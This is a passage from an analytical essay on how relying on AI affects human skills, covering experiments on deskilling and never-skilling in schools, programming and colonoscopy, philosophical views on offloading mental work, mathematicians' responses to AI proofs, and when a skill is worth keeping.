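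People who understand less would answer for less, which could reward ignorance. But they would still answer for what they knowingly let others believe by signing. If the bookkeeper knew that the owner would take the signature to cover security, and could safely have spoken up, the bookkeeper is to blame for keeping quiet. Someone who would lose their job for refusing to sign deserves much less of the blame, and whoever put them in that position deserves more.

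The company that sold the software may also be responsible, depending on what it promised and which faults it knew about. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for certain harms from defects, even without proof of carelessness. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it protects only individuals who suffer injury, property damage or loss of personal data. A business that has paid a thief has to rely on its contract, which may well disclaim liability for the fault.

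An approval would be more useful if it listed what had and hadn't been checked. Instead of signing under the word "approved", the bookkeeper could write, "Totals match last year's accounts. I have not read the code or tested what happens if someone changes a supplier's bank details." The owner could then pay somebody to test such a change, or keep releasing the payments by hand.

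## What happens to skills when AI supplies finished work

A bookkeeper's note that "Totals match last year's accounts" is useful only if the bookkeeper knows how to reconcile accounts, which people learn by doing it. If an AI system delivers the reconciliation every month, the firm gets what it needs but the bookkeeper gets no practice.

### How a skill can fade or fail to form

Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people hand part of a mental task to something outside the head, such as a shopping list or a calculator. Usually people lose nothing they wanted to keep. Offloading becomes a problem when they hand over the part of a task that would have taught them something. Richardson and colleagues, who hold that intelligence consists of trying, failing and revising, point out that nobody learns to paint by examining finished paintings. Similarly, a learner whose tool does the trying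 and revising doesn't develop the skill, even if the finished work is as good as an expert's.

Suppose the small firm takes on a trainee. After two years of AI reconciliations, the bookkeeper may have become slow and careless at doing them by hand (deskilling), and the trainee may never have learned to do them at all (never-skilling). Either of them might also lose persistence, giving up on a missing £40 after a minute despite knowing how to track it down, because the AI system normally finds it in seconds. To detect deskilling, someone has to measure the same people's skills before and after they start using AI. Detecting never-skilling requires a comparison with learners who had no AI, and detecting a loss of persistence requires a record of when people stop trying as well as what they get wrong.

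Worry about never-skilling is strongest in medicine, where Yuhe Ke and colleagues wrote about it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) takes the term from them and defines it as failing to acquire a competency that should have formed. It mentions a second-year resident whose AI-generated note on a patient was flawless, but who struggled to explain the reasoning in it. A supervisor who read only the note would have had no reason to question the resident. The paper also describes mis-skilling, in which someone learns something false and takes it for knowledge. In one experiment it cites, medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw no explanation.

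Tsim and colleagues offer a theory but no new measurements, and the account of one resident is anecdotal. Most of the experimental evidence on never-skilling comes from schoolwork, puzzles and programming.

### Pupils who lost their AI tutor

The best-known classroom experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes, while another used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest used GPT Tutor, which gave hints but not full solutions. Then everyone worked without AI.

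Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* that pupils who had used GPT Base did better during practice but later scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. In a class that would otherwise have averaged 60 marks, that is a loss of about ten marks. Pupils had used the program as a "crutch". Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) add in *Designing Against Deskilling* that most practice conversations with GPT Base included at least one request for a solution, and that the pupils didn't realise they had learned less.

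GPT Tutor, which gave hints, largely avoided the harm, but its users did no better in the end than pupils with a textbook. The experiment covered a few topics at one school and doesn't show whether the GPT Base pupils caught up later in the year. It does show that the effect of AI in the classroom depends on what the program gives pupils.

### Fractions, reading and the temptation to skip

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured persistence as well as skill. They recruited 1,222 adults online for three randomised experiments. In the first two, participants solved a series of fraction problems, and those in the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had been given each problem and its solution in advance, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar was then removed without warning,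 and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used the same design with reading comprehension.

People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a decision to stop trying.

| | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
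| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Part of the large gap in the first experiment came from a design flaw. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could solve three by copying its answers. They therefore excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more people who were weak at math in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before anyone had AI, so the 6-point gap they found there is a better estimate for fractions than the 17 points in the first.

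The evidence on persistence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the second and largest experiment, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. People who have just lost an AI that answers everything may also skip a problem out of annoyance, without any lasting change in their willingness to work. Liu and colleagues tried to allow for this by giving the other group a sidebar too and then removing it. But that sidebar held only test-taking tips or solutions people had already seen, so few people would miss it.

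They suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. Working alone then feels slower, so people ask for more answers, which makes it feel slower still. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't test either.

The people without AI did better because they had practised on eleven or twelve problems that many of the others hadn't really done. "Deskilling" is a poor name for this, since people don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. In the second experiment, 61% of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The few who ignored the AI solved 89%. Participants chose how to use the AI, though, and those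 who didn't ask it for answers may have been better at fractions or more interested in them. The groups had similar scores on the earlier test, but that test had only three easy problems and could have missed such differences.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Workers often have to learn something to finish a job, while their employer mainly wants the job finished. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recreated this situation with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. They all then took a quiz without AI.

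The Next Web's *Never-skilling* gives average quiz scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. Shen and Tamkin also report a 17% difference, but their figure of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI.

The groups differed most on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors). While working, the typical programmer without AI encountered three errors, and the typical AI user encountered one. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and programmers could fix those only by understanding it. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, notes that people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI as it writes more of the code. If people learn to find errors by making them, an assistant that prevents beginners' errors also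 removes some of the training they would need to review code later.

More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although The Next Web describes them as mostly junior engineers and treats the result as evidence about newcomers to the profession. They were new to Trio, and those without AI had higher average scores at every level of experience. The finding therefore applies to experienced programmers too, but it doesn't show what happens to someone who learns to program with AI from the first day.

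Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find and fix faults | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
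| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people again sorted themselves into them. Still, the two people with the best scores began like those who delegated everything, by having the assistant write the code, but then asked questions about it. Retyping the code by hand made no difference compared with pasting it, so effort alone doesn't seem to help. The trainee at the small firm might learn a good deal from a finished reconciliation by asking why each adjustment is there, but almost nothing by copying it out.

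### Time spent working alone

If questions can preserve learning, we can't judge much about what people learn by counting how often they use AI. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested this with logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five rules. They analysed results from 124 people, who solved puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, then alone again. The help came from a simulated AI that never made a mistake. Each request revealed the correct place of one object and lowered the person's score by a fraction of a point.

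Average performance, measured as correctly placed objects per minute, improved in all three groups. It rose by 1.95 among people with no AI, by 1.66 when help was expensive and by 1.32 when it was cheap. People with cheap help improved less than those with no AI, but they didn't lose skill. The difference between these two groups met only a loose standard of statistical significance. It was a difference in speed, as all three groups were about equally accurate in the final round.

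Wu and colleagues then estimated what predicted each person's improvement. Their result comes to roughly

improvement = 0.67 − 0.53*a* + 0.13*s*

where *a* is the person's ability at the start and *s* is the share of time they spent working before asking for help. Both are zero for an average person, and one unit is a standard deviation. People who started badly improved more, since they had more room to. Of two people with average ability, one who spent an average share of the time working alone would improve by 0.67, and one who was a standard deviation above that would improve by about 0.79. When the researchers used the number of requests in place of *s*, it predicted nothing.

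The effect of working alone is small, and its margin of error only just excludes zero. The link may also not be causal, because people who like puzzles may both work longer before asking and learn faster. But it suggests an easy experiment for the small firm, which could have the trainee attempt each reconciliation for ten minutes before opening the AI's version.

### Doctors who already had the skill

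All these people were learning or practising something, over a few sessions at most. To find out whether AI erodes a skill that people already have, researchers need experts who have used it for months and then work without it. Doctors who perform colonoscopies are a natural group to study. They search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while an AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen.

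In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. If AI caused the fall, 60 more patients in every 1,000 would have an undetected adenoma.

Margondai and colleagues summarise the critics' replies. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, and a hurried examination finds less. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become worse at seeing them. The study is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the doctors lost skill.

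*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that was planned in advance. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more.

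| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their later rate of 36.3% is weak evidence of a lasting benefit, because three of the seven did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and those three found fewer polyps than the rest. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the improvement almost vanished. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they saw neither deskilling nor lasting learning.

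With so few doctors, though, the trial can't rule out a fairly large loss. The margin of error for the experienced group's detection rate after AI runs from about 23% to about 31%. The lower figure would be a fall of five points, nearly as large as the one in the earlier study. The trial also excluded growths under 5 millimetres, and in a randomised trial that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, much of AI's benefit came from detecting small adenomas. The Norwegian trial could therefore have missed a decline in doctors' ability to notice the smallest ones.

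Some evidence suggests that training with AI does no harm. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better quality measures in later colonoscopies by doctors who had trained with AI. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences between individuals could account for the result.

A colonoscopy system also leaves most of the work with the doctor, who still has to steer the camera, watch the screen and judge each mark. Wu and colleagues cite research on chess in which the effects of AI depended on whether it showed players what to move or only where to look. The colonoscopy system shows doctors where to look. An AI system that sends the bookkeeper a finished reconciliation leaves the bookkeeper far less to do, so the Norwegian result gives little reassurance in that case.

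Pilots have relied on automation for much longer than doctors. Aviation research cited by Margondai and colleagues found that pilots' manual skills remained largely intact, but they became worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next, and their minds wandered more. This differs a little from what Bainbridge expected, since she worried that operators would lose manual skills as well as knowledge. The research suggests that the bookkeeper might still fill in a reconciliation correctly but be slower to notice that a supplier's pattern of invoices has become strange.

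### Why calculators did not ruin arithmetic

People have predicted this kind of damage before. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, that found calculators improved pupils' arithmetic and problem-solving. They also cite a 2025 analysis by Jared Benge and Michael Scullin of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, which found that those who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment.

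The calculator reviews are the more useful comparison because researchers tested pupils' skills directly. In the studies of ageing, cause and effect could be reversed, since people whose memory is failing may give up their phones and computers. Some evidence on older technology does suggest that relying on it weakens skills. People who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and it declined faster over three years, though this finding was also observational.

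A pupil with a calculator still has to turn a word problem about two trains into a sum, whereas a language model will accept the problem as it stands. Margondai and colleagues offer this as a reason why generative AI might break the pattern, since it takes over composing the answer as well as storage and arithmetic. They rightly call this a hypothesis with limited support so far, but it fits two of the experiments with learners, Liu and colleagues' and the one with programmers learning Trio. In both, AI users who mainly had the AI solve problems for them did worse than those who asked it for hints or explanations.

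AI can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which 274 people worked on mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Those given ChatGPT's hints improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given no help. Human tutors' hints led to smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference could have been chance. Maier and colleagues mention other research in which AI tutors that followed good teaching practice did better than active classroom lessons.

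These results are consistent with the Turkish experiment. In the ChatGPT trial, learners received help designed for learning, whereas the Turkish pupils with GPT Base could ask for anything and often asked for the answer. Results for programming seem to fall in between. A meta-analysis that Maier and colleagues cite found that generative AI made programmers more productive while they used it but had no significant effect on what they learned.

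### Tools that leave the work with the learner

Building tools that refuse to give answers is only a partial remedy. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer learning modes that emphasise guiding questions, but a pupil who wants the answer can open an ordinary chatbot in another window. Maier and colleagues also cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system.

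Maier and colleagues therefore tried to influence what people ask for while leaving every kind of help available. They gave 704 adults in Britain a practice fraction problem, nine more problems, and then a test of six without AI. The assistant offered guidance by default and gave a complete answer only to people who explicitly asked for one. After each problem, one group got a short message that described how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their own practice and what to watch for next. Another group got points for each correct answer: 10 if they reached it alone or with guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer. A third group got both messages and points, a fourth had the assistant with neither, and a fifth had no AI.

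| | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with messages | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The messages helped. On average, people in the groups that got them asked for a full answer on about one problem in nine and scored about 65% on the test, compared with one in six and 60% among the other AI users. The messages made people less likely to ask for a second full answer, but did not stop them from asking for a first. After asking for a full answer, people asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time with the messages and 70% without them.

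The points made people use the assistant less but did not significantly reduce requests for full answers or improve test scores. They may have discouraged useful questions along with lazy ones. A manager who wants a trainee to learn might therefore achieve more with a brief comment on which parts of the work the AI did than with a limit on how often the trainee uses it.

This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. The improvement in test scores was statistically significant on the planned one-sided test, which counts only a change in the expected direction, but would have narrowly missed significance on a stricter two-sided test. The messages also raised scores only to about the level of people who had practised without AI, as GPT Tutor's safeguards had in Turkey.

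AI alone did not do significant harm here either, although the task was much like the one Liu and colleagues had used. Maier and colleagues suspect this was because people had to ask for a full answer. Fewer than 40% of those given only AI ever did, whereas 61% of Liu and colleagues' AI users said they had used it mainly for answers. If Maier and colleagues are right, one extra step between a learner and the answer may prevent much of the harm. An agent that delivers the finished job without a conversation removes even the small effort of asking. For this reason, Shen and Tamkin expect agents to impair learning more than chatbots do, but they tested only a chatbot.

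### What happens over years

The experiments with fractions, Trio and puzzles all tested people in the same sitting. They are good evidence that learners who take answers from AI miss practice that would have helped them minutes later, but they can't show whether the gap lasts, grows or closes after an afternoon's study. An experiment by André Barcaui with undergraduates, cited by Liu and colleagues, found lasting losses after coursework with ChatGPT. Because it covered only one course, it is limited evidence about effects over a career.

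*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of use, or between older and newer versions of ChatGPT. These results give no sign that harm builds up with longer use. But the combined studies measured what students learned during an intervention, not what graduates could do after years of relying on AI at work.

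The longest record of individual learners comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest website that does not enforce restrictions on AI, from 2018 to 2025. It tracks a pattern in their practice records that it associates with AI use. Most users improved more slowly the more they showed this pattern, but users who had qualified for international contests that prohibit AI did not. Among those who joined in the AI era and reached the main university contest, users who shifted more towards the pattern had better results without AI.

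One explanation is that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better, and contests without AI select the second group. Another is that people who are losing interest rely on AI and also stop improving, in which case AI wouldn't be the cause. Practice records can't distinguish between these explanations, but they do make it hard to believe that AI has the same effect on everyone.

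For most occupations there is no such record. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why. Companies have data on how millions of people use AI, but the data show people applying skills they already have, not whether they are forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. Anthropic's figures on code per engineer illustrate the problem, since an engineer who contributes far more code than before could have become better or worse at writing it alone. The small firm could find out more about its own trainee by having the trainee handle a month of invoices without AI twice a year and keeping the results.

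## Which skills and which kinds of dependence matter

Testing the trainee without AI twice a year would show the small firm's owner whether a skill was fading, but not whether the loss mattered. People lose skills all the time, often without harm.

### Skills that people gave up

People once had to find square roots by hand. One old method is to guess the root, divide the number by the guess, and average the guess and the result. For the square root of 2, a guess of 1.5 gives 2/1.5 = 1.3333, and the average is 1.4167. Repeating the step with 1.4167 as the guess gives 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places. Few people still know how to do this or need to. A calculator does it instantly, and anyone who doubts the answer can multiply 1.4142 by itself, which takes less skill than finding the root.

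In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gives the example of navigation. Finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific problem, and satellite navigation now solves it for people with no expertise. Nguyen sees nothing to regret in that. But the US Naval Academy, which had stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, started again in 2015, partly because an enemy might interfere with the satellites.

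In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a deeper reason not to worry. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address there, while Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. On this view, someone who hands a mental task to a tool may lose nothing, because the tool has become part of their mind.

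But the notebook counts as part of Otto's memory only because he always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, although Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this was necessary. An investor who receives a valuation from an AI system has not already accepted its growth forecast, and would be unwise to trust the forecast automatically. The argument therefore suits calculators and address books better than an AI system whose answers are sometimes guesses. It also makes dependence more serious, because on this view taking Otto's notebook would damage his memory.

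### What disappears along with the work

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the god Theuth, who offers writing to an Egyptian king as an aid to memory. The king replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being wise. Socrates adds that a text can't answer questions.

Writing replaced a great deal of memorising, but it also let people build on arguments too long to keep in their heads. Socrates' own objection, that a text can't answer questions, doesn't apply in that form to a chatbot, which can. The king's objection in Plato's Phaedrus, that writing gives people the appearance of wisdom without the reality, does apply to the medical resident who submitted a flawless AI-generated note and then struggled to explain it.

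In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), the philosopher Albert Borgmann considers losses other than skill by comparing a wood-burning hearth with central heating. The hearth gave a household warmth, shared work such as cutting wood and keeping the fire going, and a place to gather. Central heating supplies only the warmth. Borgmann calls this pattern the device paradigm. A device delivers a commodity and hides the machinery that produces it, so people need no skill to enjoy the commodity and don't care if an engineer replaces a gas boiler with an electric one. The activity that used to come with the commodity disappears, often without anyone deciding to give it up.

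Borgmann wanted people to protect some activities in which the doing matters, such as running or cooking a meal and eating it together, but he didn't want them to give up central heating. The person who had to clean the hearth might have viewed it less favorably than he did, and a family can find better reasons to gather than the cold. But his account explains how people can get exactly what they asked for and still miss something.

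In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest classifies technology that takes on mental work by its effect on people. It can displace the work (harmful), enhance it (beneficial) or replace it (neutral). One of Guest's examples is the alarm clock, which does the job of the knocker-uppers who woke workers by tapping on their windows. The categories describe relationships between people and technology, so one AI assistant could fit several. Among the programmers learning Trio, AI assistance arguably enhanced the work of those who asked about concepts and displaced the work of those who had the AI write everything. Choosing the right category requires already knowing which losses are harmful.

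### Whether people can put AI down

The discussion so far assumes that people can choose what to hand over to AI. L. M. Sacasas (2026), who writes a newsletter on technology and moral life, argues in *Your AI Is Not a Tool* that AI is an environment, which leaves people much less choice than they suppose. People can pick up a tool and put it down, but an environment changes how they perceive and judge things, however carefully they behave in it. Sacasas borrows this idea from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan and the social critic Ivan Illich. Illich came to believe that people had moved from an age of tools to an age of systems, which nobody can stand outside.

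Sacasas's main evidence is nearly twenty years of smartphones and social media, which he thinks shaped even their most vigilant users. He quotes a reader at a company of 600,000 people, who says that the teams using AI most carefully are losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one. He also quotes the writer Antón Barba-Kay, who objects that "tool" implies a limited set of uses, whereas AI has as many uses as language. Barba-Kay is right about the word, because people can use AI to decide whether to do a task as well as to carry it out.

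Sacasas goes too far in saying that care is beside the point. The messages that Maier and colleagues tested made learners more careful with an AI assistant. That experiment was short, and Sacasas worries about slow changes in judgement that a fractions test would not detect, but his evidence for those changes is anecdotal. His remedy, a disciplined training of perception, also assumes that effort can make some difference.

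Margaryan and Sacasas disagree about the word "tool", but both think that people have to work at staying in charge. Margaryan's *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool* ends by quoting the philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev, who said that a machine can be a great tool only if the person using it is "a free spirit".

### Mathematicians and the purpose of a proof

Mathematics is a useful test case because a computer can check a formal proof completely. If mathematicians wanted only correct proofs, they would lose nothing by letting machines find them.

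On 11 September 2026, soon after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration of protest. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, reproduces the declaration and says it came out of a week of discussions among the medallists.

The medallists say that mathematicians want to understand shapes, numbers and natural phenomena. Famous problems served as landmarks, and a solution was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify until a student could learn them from a textbook. Teachers also chose problems to develop students' skills. Solving problems was therefore "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. AI systems can now deliver solutions directly, so a solution no longer guarantees understanding. The medallists fear that mass-producing solutions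 could "destroy fertile ground", and that ideas from AI will never become part of mathematics unless people work to develop them. They accept that AI could also speed up real understanding.

They don't mention Borgmann, but they describe a similar separation of a result from the activity that used to come with it. Collas (2026), a mathematician in Kyoto, had written a month earlier that theorems and proofs were always the "residue" of mathematics and that its product is human understanding. If Collas is right, proofs are the wrong product by which to judge AI's mathematics.

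Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, describes what people can learn from a problem they fail to solve. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at the age of about 11. One consequence of the theorem is that the difference between two cubes of positive whole numbers is never itself a cube. As far as he remembers, he wrote out the cubes, subtracted each from the next, and then did the same to the results:

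| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences of those | 12, 18, 24 |
| And again | 6, 6 |

He found that repeatedly taking the differences between consecutive *n*th powers always leads to a row of the same number, *n*! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This got him no closer to Fermat's theorem, but when he later studied such sequences at school, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

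Gowers nevertheless refused to sign. Some mathematicians, himself included, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, and he didn't want to tell them that their attitude was wrong. This is a fair objection to the medallists' claim about what mathematics is for. But as AI succeeds at solving problems, those mathematicians may lose the part of the work they like best.

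In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans asks why people can't still work on a problem after a machine has solved it. He concedes that people have trouble with self-control and that the million-dollar prize has gone. The concession about self-control is important because Liu and colleagues found that many learners who can get an answer from AI simply ask for it.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gives the best reply because he accepts the medallists' main premise. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) agrees that proving theorems was only a proxy for mathematicians' real goals. A monkey could apply the rules of deduction to the axioms for ever, proving theorems that nobody cares about. Litt then supposes that the monkey is brilliant, picks the questions people find interesting and explains its answers beautifully. People would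 still have to work to understand those answers. More mathematics means more to understand, so Litt expects a greater need for human mathematicians if universities stop treating theorems as the measure of success.

Litt's reply blames the institutions rather than the machines. Levent Doğan, whose response Proofs and Prompts published beside Nguyen's, likewise finds it strange that universities should reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, suggest hiring people based on talks, discussions and oral examinations as well as papers. The weak point is that someone has to pay people to understand what a machine has already found, and Litt thinks human understanding could plausibly stall if universities don't adapt.

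Nguyen would worry less, because mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested. Each of them does, but until recently they could assume that the people who proved a theorem had understood at least their own part of the proof.

### What people say they want to delegate

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of an everyday task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Each person considered nine of 45 scenarios, one from each area of life, and answered on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

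| Area | Average answer | Wanted AI to do none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% |
| Learning | 2.26 | 9.7% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% |
| Creative work | 1.93 | 18.3% |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 31.8% |

Across all nine areas, people wanted to hand over the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much they wanted to hand over. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with a rise of 0.47 in their answer, and each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling went with a fall of 0.08. Worry about privacy made no difference once the researchers controlled for the other factors.

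Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep some involvement, oversight or the final say. One person, for example, wanted an agent to find an appointment but ask before confirming it. But when people described in their own words how AI should do a task, they explicitly asked for review, approval or control in only 8.8% of their answers, and asked the AI to carry out the task itself in 48%. People may take the right to say no for granted, or they may care about it less than the conclusion suggests.

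The scenarios were imaginary, and most of the participants already knew AI well and liked it. People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task. Sacasas could see this as a sign of an environment shaping what people want, but people who like delegating a task would also be the first to try using AI for it.

The study asked about tasks, not the skills they require. Learning ranked near the top of the tasks people would like to delegate, even though handing over the work may defeat the purpose of learning. Many participants probably had a tutor in mind, since they also thought learning with AI would take a lot of collaboration. Still, what people would like to delegate is a poor guide to which skills they will need.

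### Four questions about a skill

The examples so far suggest four questions to ask before letting a skill go:

- Do people need it to check the product?
- Would they need it if the tool failed?
- Do they need it to learn something else?
- Do they value it for itself?

Navigating by the stars is worth keeping as a skill in case the satellites fail. Gowers's subtractions were worth doing for what they taught him, and some people would go on cooking even if a machine did it better. For most people, none of these reasons applies to finding square roots by hand.

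A "yes" is a reason to keep a skill, but the cost of practice counts too. Suppose the AI service that reconciles the small firm's accounts is down for two working days a year. Each of those days costs the firm £600 if nobody can do the job by hand and £100 if someone can, so the skill saves £1,000 a year. Four hours of practice a month at £20 an hour costs £960 a year, so the practice barely pays for itself as insurance. But it also keeps the bookkeeper able to spot mistakes in the AI's version, and a trainee who joins in learns how the accounts fit together. The owner should count these benefits too before dropping the practice.

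Not everyone needs every skill. The firm could call in an accountant when the service fails. This stops working if every firm does the same, because accountants have to train somewhere. Each firm can save money by leaving the training to others, until there is nobody left to hire. Universities and professional bodies therefore have reason to keep teaching some skills that no single employer would pay to teach.

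### A programmer and a financial analyst

The answers differ between skills within the same job:

| Skill | To check the product? | If the tool fails? | To learn something else? | For itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer: remembering exact commands | Seldom, because the computer reports most slips | Seldom, because manuals exist | A little, at the start | For a few people |
| Programmer: tracing a fault through code | Yes | Yes, if the program has to run that day | Yes, how the parts of a program interact | For many |
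| Analyst: building the spreadsheet | Partly | Before a deadline | Yes, for a trainee | For a few |
| Analyst: judging a growth forecast | Yes | Yes | Yes, how businesses grow and fail | For many |

A programmer can forget exact commands without worry, but losing the ability to trace faults is more serious. A test can show that a payment program produced the wrong total, but someone still has to find out why. Asking a second AI system will often work. It is least likely to work when both systems misunderstand the program in the same way, and then only a person who can read the code will notice the misunderstanding.

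Programmers can keep that ability without writing everything themselves. They may also learn by questioning the AI about code it has written, as the two best scorers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did. Two people are too few to base a training scheme on, so a cautious employer would also have programmers find and fix some faults without AI.

Experienced analysts can leave the valuation spreadsheet to the AI, but trainees should build a few by hand. A trainee who raises the growth rate by one point and sees the company's value jump learns that the growth rate is an assumption worth questioning. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) suggests a similar loss in his own field. When AI can give economists the right answer, fewer of them may carry marginalist thinking in their heads, the habit of asking what a little more or a little less of something would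 change. Cowen finds this prospect disturbing, although he expects AI to bring economics enormous benefits. An analyst without that habit may never ask how one more point of growth would change the company's value.

Judging forecasts is the most important skill for an analyst to keep, because nobody will know for years whether a forecast was right. That delay also makes the skill hard to practise, whereas a programmer finds out within minutes whether a repair has worked. An analyst could get quicker feedback by valuing companies from ten-year-old accounts and then looking up what happened to them, as long as the names are hidden and the analyst doesn't recognise the companies.

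Employers have little reason to pay for a skill that someone has only for enjoyment, but that person may keep it anyway. A mathematician quoted by the University of Edinburgh compares mathematical ideas to children, who must grow over the years, and thinks about them without AI. People who enjoy using a skill this way don't have to show that it is efficient.

### Depending on a tool and depending on its supplier

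A firm that can't reconcile its accounts without AI depends on a tool. If only one company's AI can do the job, the firm also depends on that company. Brake's *The Anti-conviviality of Generative AI* takes up a question Illich asked about tools in general: does the user control the tool, or do the tool and its creator control the user?

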